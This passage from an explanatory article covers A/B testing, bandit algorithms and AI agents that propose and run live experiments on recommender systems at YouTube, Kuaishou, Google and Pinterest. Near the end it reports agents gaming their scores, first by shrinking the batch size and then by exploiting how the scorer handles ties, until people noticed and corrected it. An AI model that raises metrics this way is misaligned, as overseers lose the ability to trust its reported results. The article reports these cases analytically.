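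To illustrate the claim about effort, suppose a team can spend a quarter on ten small tests, each with a 20% chance of gaining 0.3%, or on one redesign with a 10% chance of gaining 10%. If the company discards the changes that fail, the small tests gain 0.6% on average and the redesign gains 1%. But the team has an 89% chance of at least one success with the small tests, compared with 10% for the redesign. If managers judge teams every quarter, most teams will choose the small tests, although a company with many teams would gain more from the redesigns.

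The pressure to make small changes comes from how long large ones take to build and from how managers reward teams. It doesn't come from the statistics of testing, since large effects are easier to detect.

Koning, Hasan and Chatterji (2019), in *Experimentation and Startup Performance*, provide the most evidence on what happens when companies begin to test. They followed 35,918 startups week by week from April 2015 to July 2018, using databases of each startup's website software, estimated page views and news coverage. About one in six startups used an A/B testing tool at some point.

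Startups with a testing tool had 280% more page views than those without one, mostly because the two groups differed in other ways. Comparing each startup with itself over time reduced the difference to 46%. Adjusting for the number of other web technologies each startup used reduced it to about 12%, and allowing for each startup's own growth trend reduced it to 8.5%.

In a subset of 13,186 startups that had raised money, adopting a testing tool was associated with 9% to 18% more product launches. Launches should have fallen if testing made startups timid. Extreme results also became more common. The chance of a week with no page views rose by 0.7 percentage points, mainly among younger startups, and the chance of a week with more than 100,000 rose by 1.4 points, mainly among older ones. Koning and his colleagues think testing helped startups drop bad ideas sooner and expand good ones.

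In the published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), Koning, Hasan and Chatterji estimate that performance improved by 30% to 100% after a year of testing. They attribute this large gain to startups using tests as part of a broader strategy, not only for one-off, incremental changes. The large difference between the two versions suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the method.

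Nobody assigned the testing tools at random, so a startup that installed one may also have hired engineers or changed its strategy around the same time. Koning and colleagues counted a launch whenever a news headline contained "Introduces" or "Launches", so even a retailer's chatbot counted. A startup could launch more products while each became less original. Startups rarely have a product that years of tests have refined, as Google did. The study is fairly good evidence that testing doesn't stop young companies from launching new things, but it provides little evidence about mature ones.

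Research on established companies is less favorable. *Methodological Pluralism and Innovation in Data-Driven Organizations* (Allen and McDonald, 2025) summarizes earlier work as suggesting that organizations that rely heavily on data tend to produce familiar, incremental innovations at the expense of novel breakthroughs. Sales and staff records from consumer-product companies suggest that the outcome depends on how a company balances quantitative analysis with other methods. "Data-driven" covers much more than A/B tests, though, so this research can't show how much of this tradeoff is due to experiments.

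### Redesigns that lose their tests

Companies do test large changes. Koning and colleagues quote Netflix engineers who wrote in 2016 that the company had thoroughly tested even a complete redesign of its interface. Mayer (2010), then Google's vice-president for search products, announced a new design for the search page 14 months after Bowman left. Google had tested it with users for several months and launched it in 37 languages. Her announcement includes no test results, and some of the testing may have been interviews or user studies instead of randomized experiments.

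Large changes can also grow out of small ones. According to *Introduction and Motivation*, Google's new ad ranking of 2011 took more than a year and hundreds of controlled experiments. The engineers planned several changes together and layered them, rather than just keeping whichever small change won.

Kohavi, Tang and Xu also argue that most large changes fail. They write that complete redesigns commonly miss their goals and often do worse than the old site on key metrics, but they give no failure rate and name no specific redesign. Their most specific example of a failure is Bing's attempt to add a third column with search results from Facebook and Twitter. Microsoft spent more than $25 million on it over about two years, found no significant effect on key metrics and abandoned the project.

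A high failure rate is consistent with the claim about local optima. In Levinthal's model, most long jumps from a high position fail, even when much higher peaks exist. A test also compares the first version of a redesign with a page that the company may have refined for years. Suppose the redesign starts 3% behind, but further testing improves it by 0.5% a month and the old page by only 0.1%. The redesign would catch up after seven and a half months, but the company would reject it after a two-week test.

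Revising a change between tests can substantially improve the results. In *Quantifying the Value of Iterative Experimentation*, Mao and Bojinov (2021) studied seven months of experiments at LinkedIn, which tested changes on successively larger groups of users. They estimate that this approach led to an additional 20% improvement in a primary metric. They probably mean that the improvement was a fifth larger than one-off tests would have produced, since a 20% rise in the metric itself would be extraordinary for a mature product.

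Bing experimented with social results for two years, so their failure is stronger evidence than a single failed test. Their cost also shows the danger of continuing too long, since a team that believes in its redesign can always ask for a few more months.

### Finding better versions

The simplest remedy for the shop is to test removing the menu and enlarging the search box together. A test of all four combinations would also show that neither change works alone. Testing every combination isn't practical when there are many changes, so somebody has to guess which ones belong together. A designer with a clear idea of the whole page is well placed to make that guess. After a bundle wins, the team can remove its parts one at a time to find out which ones are necessary.

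A redesign also needs a longer test, so that regular users have time to adjust. The company can look separately at new users, who have no old habits. In a marketplace, a small test may miss the effect. Sellers won't rewrite their listings for 1% of buyers, for example, but they might if every buyer saw the new design. Google tested some of its ad changes in whole countries for similar reasons.

LinkedIn has gone further by accepting that a large change may score lower at first. In a 2015 statement that Koning and colleagues quote, Ya Xu, one of the company's engineering leaders, said that it tests drastic changes to see where they land, confident that "we can hill climb from there". This approach could take the shop from its current page to the better one, but the shop would have to launch a version that lost its test. It would be wise to set a deadline and keep a holdout group on the old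 page, so that it can go back if the improvement never comes.

Companies can also reserve some of their tests for unusual ideas. *Seek the Global Maximum*, a chapter from a book on A/B testing, warns that companies content with the status quo may put too much effort into fine-tuning. Jason Cohen, who writes the business blog *A Smart Bear*, suggests testing a radically different version alongside each incremental one. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend a portfolio of mostly small improvements, with a few radical ideas.

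A company can keep such a reserve without giving up much. Suppose it gains 6% a year from small changes and moves a tenth of its effort to radical ones. If it drops its least promising small tests first, it gives up at most about 0.6% a year, so one radical success worth 6% every ten years would roughly make up for the loss. But managers would have to accept several years in which the reserve produced nothing, and meanwhile they couldn't easily tell whether it was sensible or wasteful.

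## Yahoo, Netflix and Spotify: from reviewed tests to bandits

In most of the tests described so far, the split between versions stayed fixed until people reviewed the results and decided what to launch. A bandit algorithm automates part of that decision by moving traffic toward the better-performing variants while the test runs, so most users may see the winner before anyone reviews the results. This saves time, but the company has to decide in advance how to measure which variant is better.

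The name "bandit" comes from slot machines, or "one-armed bandits". A gambler faces several machines with unknown payout rates, and each pull gives information about only one of them. Exploration means trying a machine to learn about it, and exploitation means playing the one that looks best so far. On a website, the variants are the machines and each visitor is a pull.

Regret is the expected loss from not showing everyone the best variant. If p* is the best variant's conversion rate and pᵢ is the rate of the variant that visitor i saw, then

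regret after T visitors = (p* − p₁) + (p* − p₂) + … + (p* − p_T)

If two variants convert at 5% and 6%, an even split has a regret of one conversion for every 200 visitors. Pure exploitation could be worse, because after a few unlucky results the software might keep showing the 5% variant indefinitely. A simple compromise, epsilon-greedy, shows a random variant to a small share of visitors, such as 10%, and the variant with the best results so far to the rest. At that setting, it keeps showing the worse variant to about 5% of visitors, however strong the evidence becomes.

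### Thompson sampling with two variants

Thompson sampling explores less as the evidence builds up. Spotify's *What is a Multi-Armed Bandit?* says that it tends to work best in practice for websites. For each variant, the software keeps a Beta distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible conversion rate is. It starts as Beta(1, 1), under which all rates are equally plausible. For each visitor, the software then

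1. draws a random rate from each variant's distribution,
2. shows the visitor the variant with the higher draw, and
3. adds 1 to the first number of that variant's distribution if the visitor converts, or to the second number if not.

Suppose variant A converts at 5% and variant B at 6%, and the shop updates the distributions after every 2,000 visitors. The results might look like this:

| Round | Share shown B | Conversions, A | Conversions, B | A's distribution afterwards | B's distribution afterwards |
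|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 55 of 1,000 | 54 of 1,000 | Beta(56, 946) | Beta(55, 947) |
| 2 | 46% | 52 of 1,080 | 58 of 920 | Beta(108, 1,974) | Beta(113, 1,809) |
| 3 | 83% | 18 of 340 | 101 of 1,660 | Beta(126, 2,296) | Beta(214, 3,368) |
| 4 | 90% | 9 of 200 | 110 of 1,800 | Beta(135, 2,487) | Beta(324, 5,058) |

B is unlucky in the first round, but the two curves still overlap almost completely, so B has the higher draw for 46% of visitors in the second round. By the fifth round, that share is about 95%.

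An ordinary test with 80% power would need about 16,000 visitors to detect this difference. An even split would show A to 8,000 of them and lose about 80 conversions. The bandit would show A to about 2,900 and lose 29 if its later rounds follow the true rates.

Whether those 50 extra conversions matter depends on how long the shop will use the winner. If a million people visit afterwards, choosing B adds 10,000 conversions, and the 50 gained during the test are trivial by comparison. A news headline may have only a few thousand readers after a test ends, so most of the possible gain comes during the test.

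### Yahoo's front page

Yahoo had this problem with the most prominent panel on its front page, which highlighted one article from a pool that editors refreshed every hour. Li, Chu and colleagues (2010), in *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation*, proposed choosing the article with a contextual bandit. An ordinary bandit looks for the best article overall, but a contextual bandit uses information about each user, so it can learn that one article suits young readers and another suits older ones.

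Their algorithm, LinUCB, predicts each article's click rate for each reader, adds a margin for uncertainty and shows the article with the highest total. If one article has a predicted rate of 5.0% with a margin of 0.2 points, and another has 4.6% with a margin of 0.8, LinUCB shows the second, because its total is 5.4% and the first article's is 5.2%. As readers see that article, the margin shrinks, and LinUCB drops it unless its click rate proves high.

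Li and colleagues tested LinUCB on records from May 2009, when Yahoo had shown randomly chosen articles on a random share of visits. They went through about 36 million of these recorded events in order. Whenever LinUCB picked the article that the reader had seen, they counted the click or non-click and let the algorithm learn from it. They skipped all other events. With 20 articles in the pool, this method, called replay, would use about one event in 20. Because Yahoo had chosen the articles at random, the events they kept fairly represent how LinUCB would have performed with live readers, provided that one reader's response doesn't depend on what others saw.

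The table gives click rates as multiples of the rate for randomly chosen articles. In the last column, the algorithms could learn from only 1% of the data.

| Method | All data | 1% of data |
|---|---|---|
| Epsilon-greedy, one choice for all readers | 1.60 | 1.23 |
| Simple bandit in each of five reader groups | 1.78 | 1.40 |
| LinUCB, learning about each article separately | 1.80 | 1.38 |
| LinUCB, sharing information between articles | 1.73 | 1.48 |

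With all the data, the best version of LinUCB got 12.5% more clicks than epsilon-greedy. But epsilon-greedy already got 60% more than random choice, so most of the benefit came from discovering which articles were popular with everyone. Dividing readers into five groups produced nearly all of the rest. LinUCB helped most when data were scarce, because the version that shares information could apply what it learned about one article to similar ones.

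The comparison covers one week and measures only clicks. Yahoo's editors still chose the pool, so the software could promote only articles they had approved.

### Netflix's artwork

Netflix used a similar method to choose which image to show a member for each film or series. Slides from a Netflix talk at the software conference QCon (2018) describe the context as the member, device and page, and include an epsilon-greedy example that sometimes shows a random image. According to a summary by Reforge, a training company for technology workers, Netflix also looked at the quality of viewing, so that the model wouldn't learn to favor images that lead people to start films they don't enjoy.

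Netflix first compared models by replay, then A/B tested the most promising personalized bandits against bandits that chose the same image for everyone. Personalization produced a "significant lift" in the company's core metrics, but the summary gives no figure.

*Multimedia Asset Personalization via Multimodal Embeddings at Netflix* (Kong, Abbasi and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system, in which a model selects images once a day for each member's 500 or so most relevant titles. Other titles get the image that is most popular overall. A small share of traffic still receives random images with known probabilities, and Netflix uses this data to score new models offline. If an image had a 10% chance of appearing, a play counts as ten, to make up for the times when a different image was randomly selected.

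The old models identified images only by number, so they had nothing to go on when an image was new. Netflix also trained a separate model for each of five image shapes. Its engineers considered adding a description of the picture's content, produced by another model, and merging the five models into one. They tested both changes, separately and together, for at least four weeks:

| Version | Change in Netflix's core discovery metric |
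|---|---|
| Picture content only | −0.03% (not significant) |
| Merged model only | +0.02% (not significant) |
| Both | +0.127% (p < 0.005) |

This is a real example of two changes that seem useless alone but produce a gain together, like the invented menu and search box. The likely reason is that the separate models had too little data to learn from picture content, while the merged model had enough data but no way to recognize a new image. The evidence is stronger for the gain than for the interaction. If the groups were of equal size, the p-value implies that the interaction was at least two standard errors from zero, so it may be only just significant.

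Netflix launched the combined version before a redesign of its TV app that made one of the less common image shapes the main one. For a month it kept a small group on the old models. Compared with that group, the new version raised the discovery metric by 0.233% and streaming hours by 0.184%. Kong and colleagues extrapolate the streaming gain to roughly 350 million hours a year. That estimate is probably too high, because the old models were at their worst during the redesign and would have improved as they collected data on the new shape.

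Netflix also uses an offline check to decide which models of video previews to test live. Kong and colleagues say the check hasn't yet discarded a model that would have won. They can't know this for models that never had a live test, and the two that had one produced almost identical gains of 0.187% and 0.193%.

### Tuning continuous settings

Bandits work well for choosing among a few images or headlines, but many product decisions involve setting numbers, such as the weight a ranking formula gives to a post's age. Ten weights with only five possible values each make nearly 10 million combinations.

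Bayesian optimization uses the results of past tests to choose which of such settings to test next. A company first tests a handful of settings, each on its own random group of users. It then fits a Gaussian process, a model which assumes that similar settings give similar results, and uses it to predict the result of every untested setting, with a margin of error. Next, the company tests settings whose predicted results are good, or uncertain enough that they could turn out to be good, and repeats the process.

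For example, suppose weights of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 change time spent in an app by +0.1%, +0.6% and +0.2%. The model might predict a gain of 0.6% for a weight of 0.55, give or take 0.2 percentage points, and 0.4% for a weight of 0.35, give or take 0.5 points. The weight of 0.35 is worth testing despite its lower prediction, because its true gain could be as high as 0.9%, compared with 0.8% for the weight of 0.55.

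Facebook had run dozens of such optimizations, including tuning a ranking system and finding good compiler settings for its server software, according to *Constrained Bayesian Optimization with Noisy Experiments* (2017). The method has to allow for the noise in A/B tests.

Long tests are a bigger difficulty, because five rounds of eight weeks would take most of a year. *Bayesian Optimization for Policy Search via Online-Offline Experimentation* (2019) combines live tests with offline experiments, which can try many more settings but are less reliable. Feng, Daulton and colleagues at Meta have since worked on combining short and long live tests in *Experimenting, fast and slow* (2025).

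An invented example shows why combining short and long tests helps. Suppose three-day tests of three, five and seven notifications a week raise app use by 1%, 2% and 3%. Long tests of three and seven give +0.8% and −0.5%, so the short tests overestimated the effect by 0.2 percentage points for three notifications and 3.5 for seven. If the error grows linearly with the number of notifications, it is about 1.85 points for five, and the corrected estimate is only +0.15%. The company can conclude that five is probably a worse choice than three without running a long test of it.

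### What automation gives up

A company that lets a bandit choose the winner measures the winner's advantage less precisely. After 16,000 visitors in the shop example, only about 2,900 have seen A, so the standard error of the difference is 0.45 percentage points, compared with 0.36 for an even split.

Changing the split during a test can also create a difference that doesn't exist. Suppose two identical variants convert at 4% on Friday and 6% on Saturday, with 10,000 visitors each day. If chance leads the bandit to raise B's share from 50% on Friday to 90% on Saturday, the totals will be

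- A: 260 conversions from 6,000 visitors, or 4.3%
- B: 740 conversions from 14,000 visitors, or 5.3%

B appears to win by almost three standard errors, only because more of its visitors came on Saturday. Comparing the variants within each day would fix this example, but analysts also have to correct for the influence of earlier results on the split. A variant with a bad start gets few further visitors, so its estimate may stay low.

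Bandits usually maximize a single number. That number can be a weighted score that combines several metrics, but such a score has the same weakness as an OEC without guardrails. The number also has to be available quickly. If the shop cares about whether customers return after a month, the bandit has no data to learn from during the first month, and an ordinary two-week test would have ended by then.

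Finally, switching to a bandit removes the person who would notice that a win looks odd. Suppose a bug raised the shop's conversion rate from 5% to 6.5%, much as the bug in Bing's search results raised revenue. After the first 2,000 visitors, Thompson sampling would typically show the broken version to about 92% of people. An ordinary test would keep the broken version at its original share of users until someone read the results and asked why they were so good. An alarm for unusually large gains would help in both cases, but only if the company sends it to someone with the authority to stop the bandit.

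### Spotify's separation and the case against it

Spotify uses bandits to personalize its app but not to test changes. In January 2026, Zhao and Schultzberg explained in *Why We Use Separate Tech Stacks for Personalization and Experimentation* that the two jobs need different systems. Personalization needs many kinds of models, fresh data about each user and very fast answers, while experimentation needs simple, reliable methods that many teams can use at once. In one year, 58 teams ran 520 experiments on the home page of Spotify's mobile app alone.

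They give the example of a "Buy Now" button whose color and text a contextual bandit chooses for each customer. Because the best button can differ between customers, the test evaluates the whole system. An A/B test that gives some users the bandit and others the original button can show whether the bandit does better. On this view, a contextual bandit is a product feature and needs testing like any other.

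Spotify also has a cultural reason for leaving bandits out of its experimentation platform. Ankargren argues in *How Experimental Evidence Travels Through Your Organization* that a complicated analysis may be less useful than a simple one if the people making the decision don't understand or trust it. Spotify also claims that in its fifteen years of experiments, optimizing one metric in real time found a local maximum while something unmeasured got worse. It gives no examples, and it sells the platform, so it has a commercial interest in this argument.

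Other companies have argued for more automation. Stitch Fix (2018), an online clothing retailer, pointed out that what works on customers today may not work tomorrow, so a company has to keep checking. This is a good argument for continued exploration, but the basic form of Thompson sampling hardly explores after a million visitors because its probability curves have become so narrow. Engineers therefore have to give old data less weight.

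Amazon used Thompson sampling to choose several parts of a promotional box at once. *An efficient bandit algorithm for real-time multivariate optimization* (2017) reports that within a week the algorithm found a layout that increased purchases by 21% over the median layout. Amazon would not otherwise have used the median layout, so the gain over its designers' best guess may have been much smaller. Still, testing the layouts in pairs would have taken far longer.

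Researchers have also tried to remove the drawbacks. In *Adaptive A/B Tests and Simultaneous Treatment Parameter Optimization*, Wu, Zheng and colleagues (2022) consider a new ad system with an adjustable threshold for blocking irrelevant ads. Their method searches for the best threshold and, in the same experiment, estimates whether the new system beats the old one. The search keeps trying thresholds on either side of the best one, where results are worse, so a simple average would underestimate the new system. Their method measures results at two distances on each side and gives a valid confidence interval. But it assumes that results have only one peak as the threshold changes, and they tested it only in numerical experiments.

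*Optimization-Driven Adaptive Experimentation* (2024) proposes changing the split at most ten times during an experiment, with a method that can account for shifting conditions and limits on other metrics. Spotify's objection about guardrails therefore applies more to ordinary bandits than to adaptive methods in general. But most experiments in practice keep a fixed split, according to the paper.

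The two sides partly agree, because Spotify recommends bandits for choosing ads and headlines, where results arrive quickly and mistakes do little harm. A permanent change to a product is worth measuring precisely and broadly, even if half the users get the worse version for a few weeks, because any harm that goes unnoticed would become part of the baseline for later tests.

### A test around the learning system

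Many large companies now combine the two methods. A bandit or another learned model chooses what each user sees, and an A/B test decides which version of that model the company uses. The model learning from data is the inner loop, and the company's changes to the model or its goal are the outer loop. At Netflix, the decisions about artwork divide like this:

| Decision | How Netflix makes it | How often |
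|---|---|---|
| Which image a member sees | The model's predictions | Daily |
| Which version of the model to use | Offline scores, then an A/B test | Tests last at least four weeks |
| How much each kind of viewer response counts | Scores intended to reflect long-term satisfaction | Not given |

People can't review millions of image choices a day, but they can review a test of the model that makes them. This outer test can also use metrics that the model doesn't maximize. Companies may keep this final test even where a bandit helps to run the outer loop. In *RecHarness*, Ling, Li and colleagues (2026) used Thompson sampling at the Chinese video company Kuaishou to choose which part of a recommendation model an AI agent should modify next. They then ran a seven-day A/B test of the selected version.

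In Yahoo's data, the best version of LinUCB got 80% more clicks than random choice when it could learn from all of it, but only 38% more when it could learn from 1%. A company that tests a new bandit on 1% of users, and lets it learn only from them, may therefore reject a system that would beat the existing one with full traffic.

An A/B test of two models also can't reveal harm that both cause. If both models learn to favor images that exaggerate how exciting a film is, members in both groups will be equally disappointed, and the test will show no difference. To detect this, Netflix would need a third group that sees images chosen without regard to what makes people press play.

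## YouTube and Kuaishou: AI agents that propose and test changes

At Netflix, engineers come up with the new artwork models and write the code, and A/B tests compare the results. In 2026, Google, Kuaishou and Pinterest described systems in which AI agents do much of the engineers' work. An agent here is a large language model that can use tools such as a code editor and a database, and gets the result of each step before choosing the next. In the most complete systems, agents propose a change to a recommender system, write the code, launch the live test and read the result before proposing another change.

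Bayesian optimization also uses past results to choose the next test, but engineers must first define the settings it can vary. An agent can write a new formula or add a new part to a model.

### YouTube's fast and slow agents

YouTube first used its agents on the model that ranks recommended videos on the page where people watch. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Recommendation System*, describe the task as an optimization problem with two levels:

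θ*(Φ) = the weights θ that minimize the training error L(θ, Φ)

Φ* = the configuration Φ that maximizes M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

The weights θ are the numbers the model learns from data. The model uses them to predict a reward, which YouTube calculates from people's behavior, and ranks videos by that prediction. The configuration Φ covers what engineers decide before training: the model's structure, the formula for the reward, and the optimizer, the method that adjusts the weights. M stands for YouTube's main metrics in live tests, and G for limits on factors such as training costs. Training, the inner loop, takes hours and needs no engineer. Engineers used to search for a better Φ themselves, but agents now run most of that outer loop.

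The offline agent, the fast part of the system, uses Google's language model Gemini 2.5 Pro. It runs every five minutes to propose changes, start training jobs or score the results on recorded data. Google split it into specialized agents for optimizers, model structure and rewards, because an agent given all the code began to hallucinate. A typical proposal changes about ten lines of a roughly thousand-line model definition.

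The online agent is the slow part and runs once a day. It ranks the candidates, trains the best ones and tests them on live traffic. It also ends the tests of candidates that have dropped out of the top group and collects metrics for the rest.

Both agents read a shared journal of every configuration tried, with its offline score and any live results. For example, the offline agent proposed replacing the ranking model's optimizer, Adagrad, with RMSprop, another standard optimizer. The training error fell, the new version did well in a live test, and the result went into the journal for both agents to build on.

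In an offline comparison with six runs of 70 ideas each, agents that could read the journal found clearly better optimizer settings than agents with no history. Wang and colleagues also say it is critical to tell the model that it is an expert engineer, but the evidence is weak because the results with and without that instruction overlap almost completely.

The online agent's guardrails are set by a line in its prompt, the instructions it receives. In the published example, the agent must keep "Metric#3" from rising by more than 1%. Wang and colleagues don't describe any separate software that enforces the limits, and a language model can overlook an instruction or misjudge a noisy result. At Spotify, software calculates whether a change has passed each guardrail test.

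### What YouTube gained

The table shows the main changes, with 95% confidence intervals. The last change comes from a different part of YouTube, where Google later tried the same agents.

| Change | YouTube as a whole | The part of YouTube tested |
|---|---|---|
| New optimizer (RMSprop) | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New "gated" model structure | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
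| Refinement of that structure | −0.02% (−0.05 to 0.01) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New reward formula | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| New settings in the reward | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |
| "Wide & Deep" structure, elsewhere | +0.08% (0.04 to 0.13) | +1.10% (0.98 to 1.22) |

These gains are small but plausible for a mature product. Refining the gated structure may only have moved activity from other parts of YouTube to the watch page. The agents also made training eight times faster without a significant loss on either metric.

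Google compared the agents' improvements with all launches on the same page in the previous six months. On average, they beat 64% of the human launches on the YouTube-wide metric and 73% on the local one. These figures may be weaker evidence than they seem, because a few large gains can raise an average above most launches. For example, if nine human launches each gained 0.03% and a tenth gained 0.5%, the average gain would be 0.077%, which is higher than 90% of those launches.

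The difference in speed is larger. Engineers ran about one to ten experiments a week, and the agents ran about a hundred. Language model fees came to about $20,000 over six months, not counting the computers that trained the candidates. At a hundred a week, the agents would run about 2,600 experiments in six months. The published results cover nine changes, and Wang and colleagues don't say how many others failed or how many reached a live test. Without those numbers, readers can't compare the agents' success rate with the 8% to 33% that companies report for human ideas.

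### An agent rewrites the reward

A better optimizer helps the model predict the same reward more accurately, while a new reward formula changes what the model predicts and therefore which videos it ranks first.

The agent that specialized in rewards first searched records of user behavior for signals that correlate with engagement, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It compared rewards by how well each new model's predictions matched outcomes such as long watches. It couldn't compare them by training error, because an easily predicted reward gives a small error even if it is a poor goal. The online agent then tested the best candidates on users.

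The old reward had the form (A + B) × C. The agent multiplied this by a new factor:

N = max(floor, 1 − max(0, x)/scale)

Wang and colleagues say that the factor reflects whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. They don't disclose what x measures, what A, B and C stand for, or the values of the floor and the scale. Under the formula, as x grows, the reward shrinks until it reaches the floor, and a video with no value for x gets the full reward.

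Suppose x is the number of minutes since the viewer last touched the screen, with a scale of 60 and a floor of 0.2. A video that played after 30 minutes without a touch would earn half the usual reward, and one that played after 48 minutes or more would earn a fifth. The model would learn to favor videos that people choose over those they leave running. That might suit someone who has fallen asleep, but not someone listening to a long concert. The real signal may be quite different, and the published results don't show which kinds of videos or viewers gained or lost from the change.

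The paper also omits the names of the main metrics and guardrails. It describes the goal as long-term user satisfaction in some places and long-term engagement in others, which are different. People still chose the metrics used to judge the new reward, so the agent changed the inner loop's target but not the outer loop's.

Agents later adjusted four numbers in the reward, using only live tests. In two weeks they found settings that improved both metrics, which engineers had failed to do in several months.

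*RecEvolve* (Pan, Rungta and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar change to another Google recommender in more detail. The agents weighted each training example by the square root of watch time, so a 16-minute view counts four times as much as a one-minute view. This weighting produced the largest single gain in the offline score. The final model, which combined it with many other changes, raised a measure of user satisfaction by 3.77% in a live test, but the paper reports no confidence interval.

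### AgentX: 374 ideas in three weeks

Kuaishou has published the failures as well as the successes of its system, AgentX. Over three weeks, three parallel "workers" produced 374 ideas for the main video feed and the local-services business. Of these, 106 passed review, 100 reached a live test, and 10 did well enough for full release.

One in ten tests therefore succeeded, about the same as at Booking.com or Netflix. The success rate per idea was 2.7%, compared with 5.1% for Kuaishou's engineers, who discard more of their weak ideas before proposing them. If the company used the usual 5% significance threshold and the unsuccessful ideas had no effect, about two of the ten successes would be false positives.

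The eight launchable changes to the main feed increased time spent in the app by 0.561% in total, or about 0.07% each. *AgentX* reports that an engineer averaged 0.08 launchable changes and a gain of 0.0167% per week, which implies about 0.2% per change. Engineers' launchable changes therefore had about three times the effect, but each AgentX worker produced so many more changes that its weekly gain was 3.7 times an engineer's. *AgentX* reports no confidence interval or holdout comparison for the 0.561% total.

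Of the rejected ideas, 65% were never tested because another experiment or a holdout already controlled the parameter that the agent proposed to change. Layers like Google's don't prevent such conflicts, which will become more common as agents propose changes faster.

The Kuaishou team attributes 91% of the rejections to its platform and data and 9% to the agents. This split is generous to the agents, because the 91% includes ideas that repeated earlier experiments and ideas that needed data the company didn't have, which together made up about a fifth of all rejections. The team also recorded only one reason per idea and checked for conflicts first, so it counted a weak idea as a conflict if its parameter was in use.

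One case shows how an agent used a test result to revise its proposal. The goal was to increase watch time, and the agent proposed favoring videos that people share, save or replay. If B is a video's existing score and P measures this later behavior, the new score was

S₁ = B × (1 + βP)

Watch time rose by only 0.021%, and the number of active devices fell slightly. The agent concluded that the formula also promoted bait, meaning videos that attract shares without being good. Its second version was

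S₂ = B′ × (1 + β(u) × max(P − τ, 0))

where B′ is a score based more on watch time, β(u) varies with how active the user is, and τ is a minimum level of P. Watch time rose by 0.071%, and the guardrails remained stable.

The agent called the minimum a quality filter, but the formula has no separate measure of quality. If τ is 0.3, a bait video with P = 0.9 gets a boost, while a good video that few people share gets none. The agent also changed three things at once, so the test can't show whether the filter helped.

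AgentX combines several business goals into one score. Its "guardrail veto" blocks a change outright only when the loss is severe. A human reviewer decides on moderate losses, and some metrics are just for monitoring. The system records each failure and its likely cause so that later agents can avoid repeating it.

AgentX also rewrites its agents' instructions. It runs the old and new instructions on the same tasks and keeps the new ones only if they score better. In five rounds, the score of the agent that proposes ideas rose from 75% to 98%. Another language model assigned these scores, so the gain may not mean more successful experiments.

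### A/B Agent: a formula for choosing the next test

Jiang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A/B Agent*, describe a later Kuaishou system, which they tested on shopping recommendations. It looks up similar past experiments, proposes a strategy, and revises it after each live test. To compare the versions it has tried, it calculates

U = Σ wⱼρⱼΔⱼ − λ Σ wₖ max(0, −ρₖΔₖ)

The first sum covers the metrics the company wants to raise, and the second covers the guardrails. Each Δ is a measured change, w is its weight, and ρ is the confidence in the measurement, from 0 to 1. Losses on guardrails reduce the score, but gains add nothing. The number λ sets how heavily the losses count.

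Suppose a change raises sales by 4% with a confidence of 0.9 and lowers watch time by 0.5%. With weights of 1 and λ = 5, the score is 1.35 if the confidence in the loss is also 0.9, but 3.1 if it is only 0.2. The formula therefore favors changes whose harm is measured with low confidence. A launch rule that accepts any interval containing zero has a similar effect. The system also treats guardrails as hard limits when it screens strategies before a test.

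In eight days and five rounds, the agent found a strategy that raised the value of goods sold by 4.8% (interval 2.4% to 7.3%). Human experts worked on the same problem for 14 days and ten rounds and reached 2.7% (−0.2% to 5.6%). If these are 95% intervals from independent tests, the difference of about 2.1 percentage points has a standard error of 1.9, so chance could easily explain it. Picking the best of five rounds also tends to exaggerate the agent's result, and the last round took only two days.

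Jiang and colleagues report gains on all four guardrail metrics, but every interval includes zero. Watch time could have fallen by as much as 0.08%, and sales through live streams by as much as 0.4%.

### Inflated scores and tiny changes

Agents can also raise a score without improving the product. In one RecEvolve session, the score rose when the agents reduced the batch size, the number of examples the model handles at once, from about 8,000 to 1,000, but the model hadn't become any better at finding what people wanted. It had to pick out the right item from the others in the same batch, so a smaller batch made the task easier. Random ranking would put the right item in the top 50 about 0.6% of the time with 8,000 candidates and 5% with 1,000.

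People noticed and restored the earlier version. Pan and colleagues don't explain how, and they don't credit the system's critic, an agent that reviews proposals before they run. A live test would probably have exposed the trick, since users choose from the real catalog rather than a training batch. But live metrics can also mislead, as they did when the Bing bug raised revenue.

Pinterest found a different weakness in its scoring. *Weight Coding* (Hou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that directly edits the numbers inside a trained model. The original scoring program counted only the candidates that scored strictly higher than the right answer, so ties did not lower the model's result. In a diagnostic check, an edit that made items look alike to the model raised the result from 0.626 to 0.639. The team added a version of the measure that ranks tied items ahead of the right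 answer, and set aside some days of data that the agent could never use to choose its edits.

The YouTube agents, by contrast, were too cautious. Without other instructions, they proposed tiny changes, such as a learning rate of 0.1 followed by one of 0.11. Google now tells them how many proposals should explore, refine or innovate. RecEvolve also stalled after its 40th idea, when its agents made small adjustments that all failed. They sometimes retested ideas that had already failed. Agents can thus get stuck at a local optimum even without managers who reward small, safe steps.

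Every live result from these systems comes from the company that built the system. Researchers at universities in China and Singapore ran an outside test, *AutoRSE* (Tian, Fang and colleagues, 2026), in which agents tried to improve six recommendation models using public data, one graphics processor and 12 hours per run. The researchers hid the answers to the final test from the agents. The agents beat the original model in 35 of the 42 combinations of agent and task, and the average gain across all 42 was 16.1%. Gains averaged 29% on newer kinds of recommender but only 3% on predicting clicks, a task engineers have worked on for years.

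Most of the improvements came from adjusting settings, changing the training procedure or combining several models. New algorithms were rare, and the agents did better when researchers gave them ideas from recent papers or human experts. The study had no users or live tests, so it doesn't show whether YouTube's or Kuaishou's results would hold up. But its findings are consistent with YouTube's list of successes, which includes standard optimizers and new settings for an existing formula. Wang and colleagues argue that new structures and rewards offer the largest opportunities. That was true in the second part of YouTube, but adjusting four numbers produced the largest local gain on the watch page.

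### What people still check

The companies leave different decisions to people. *AgenticRecTune* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for Google Discover, a feed of recommended articles and videos, in which one agent proposes settings and a second criticizes them and picks the best. Adding the second agent raised the gain in an engagement metric from 0.29% to 0.75%, again reported without confidence intervals. The paper describes the system as no longer needing human effort, but a person has to review every test before it starts.

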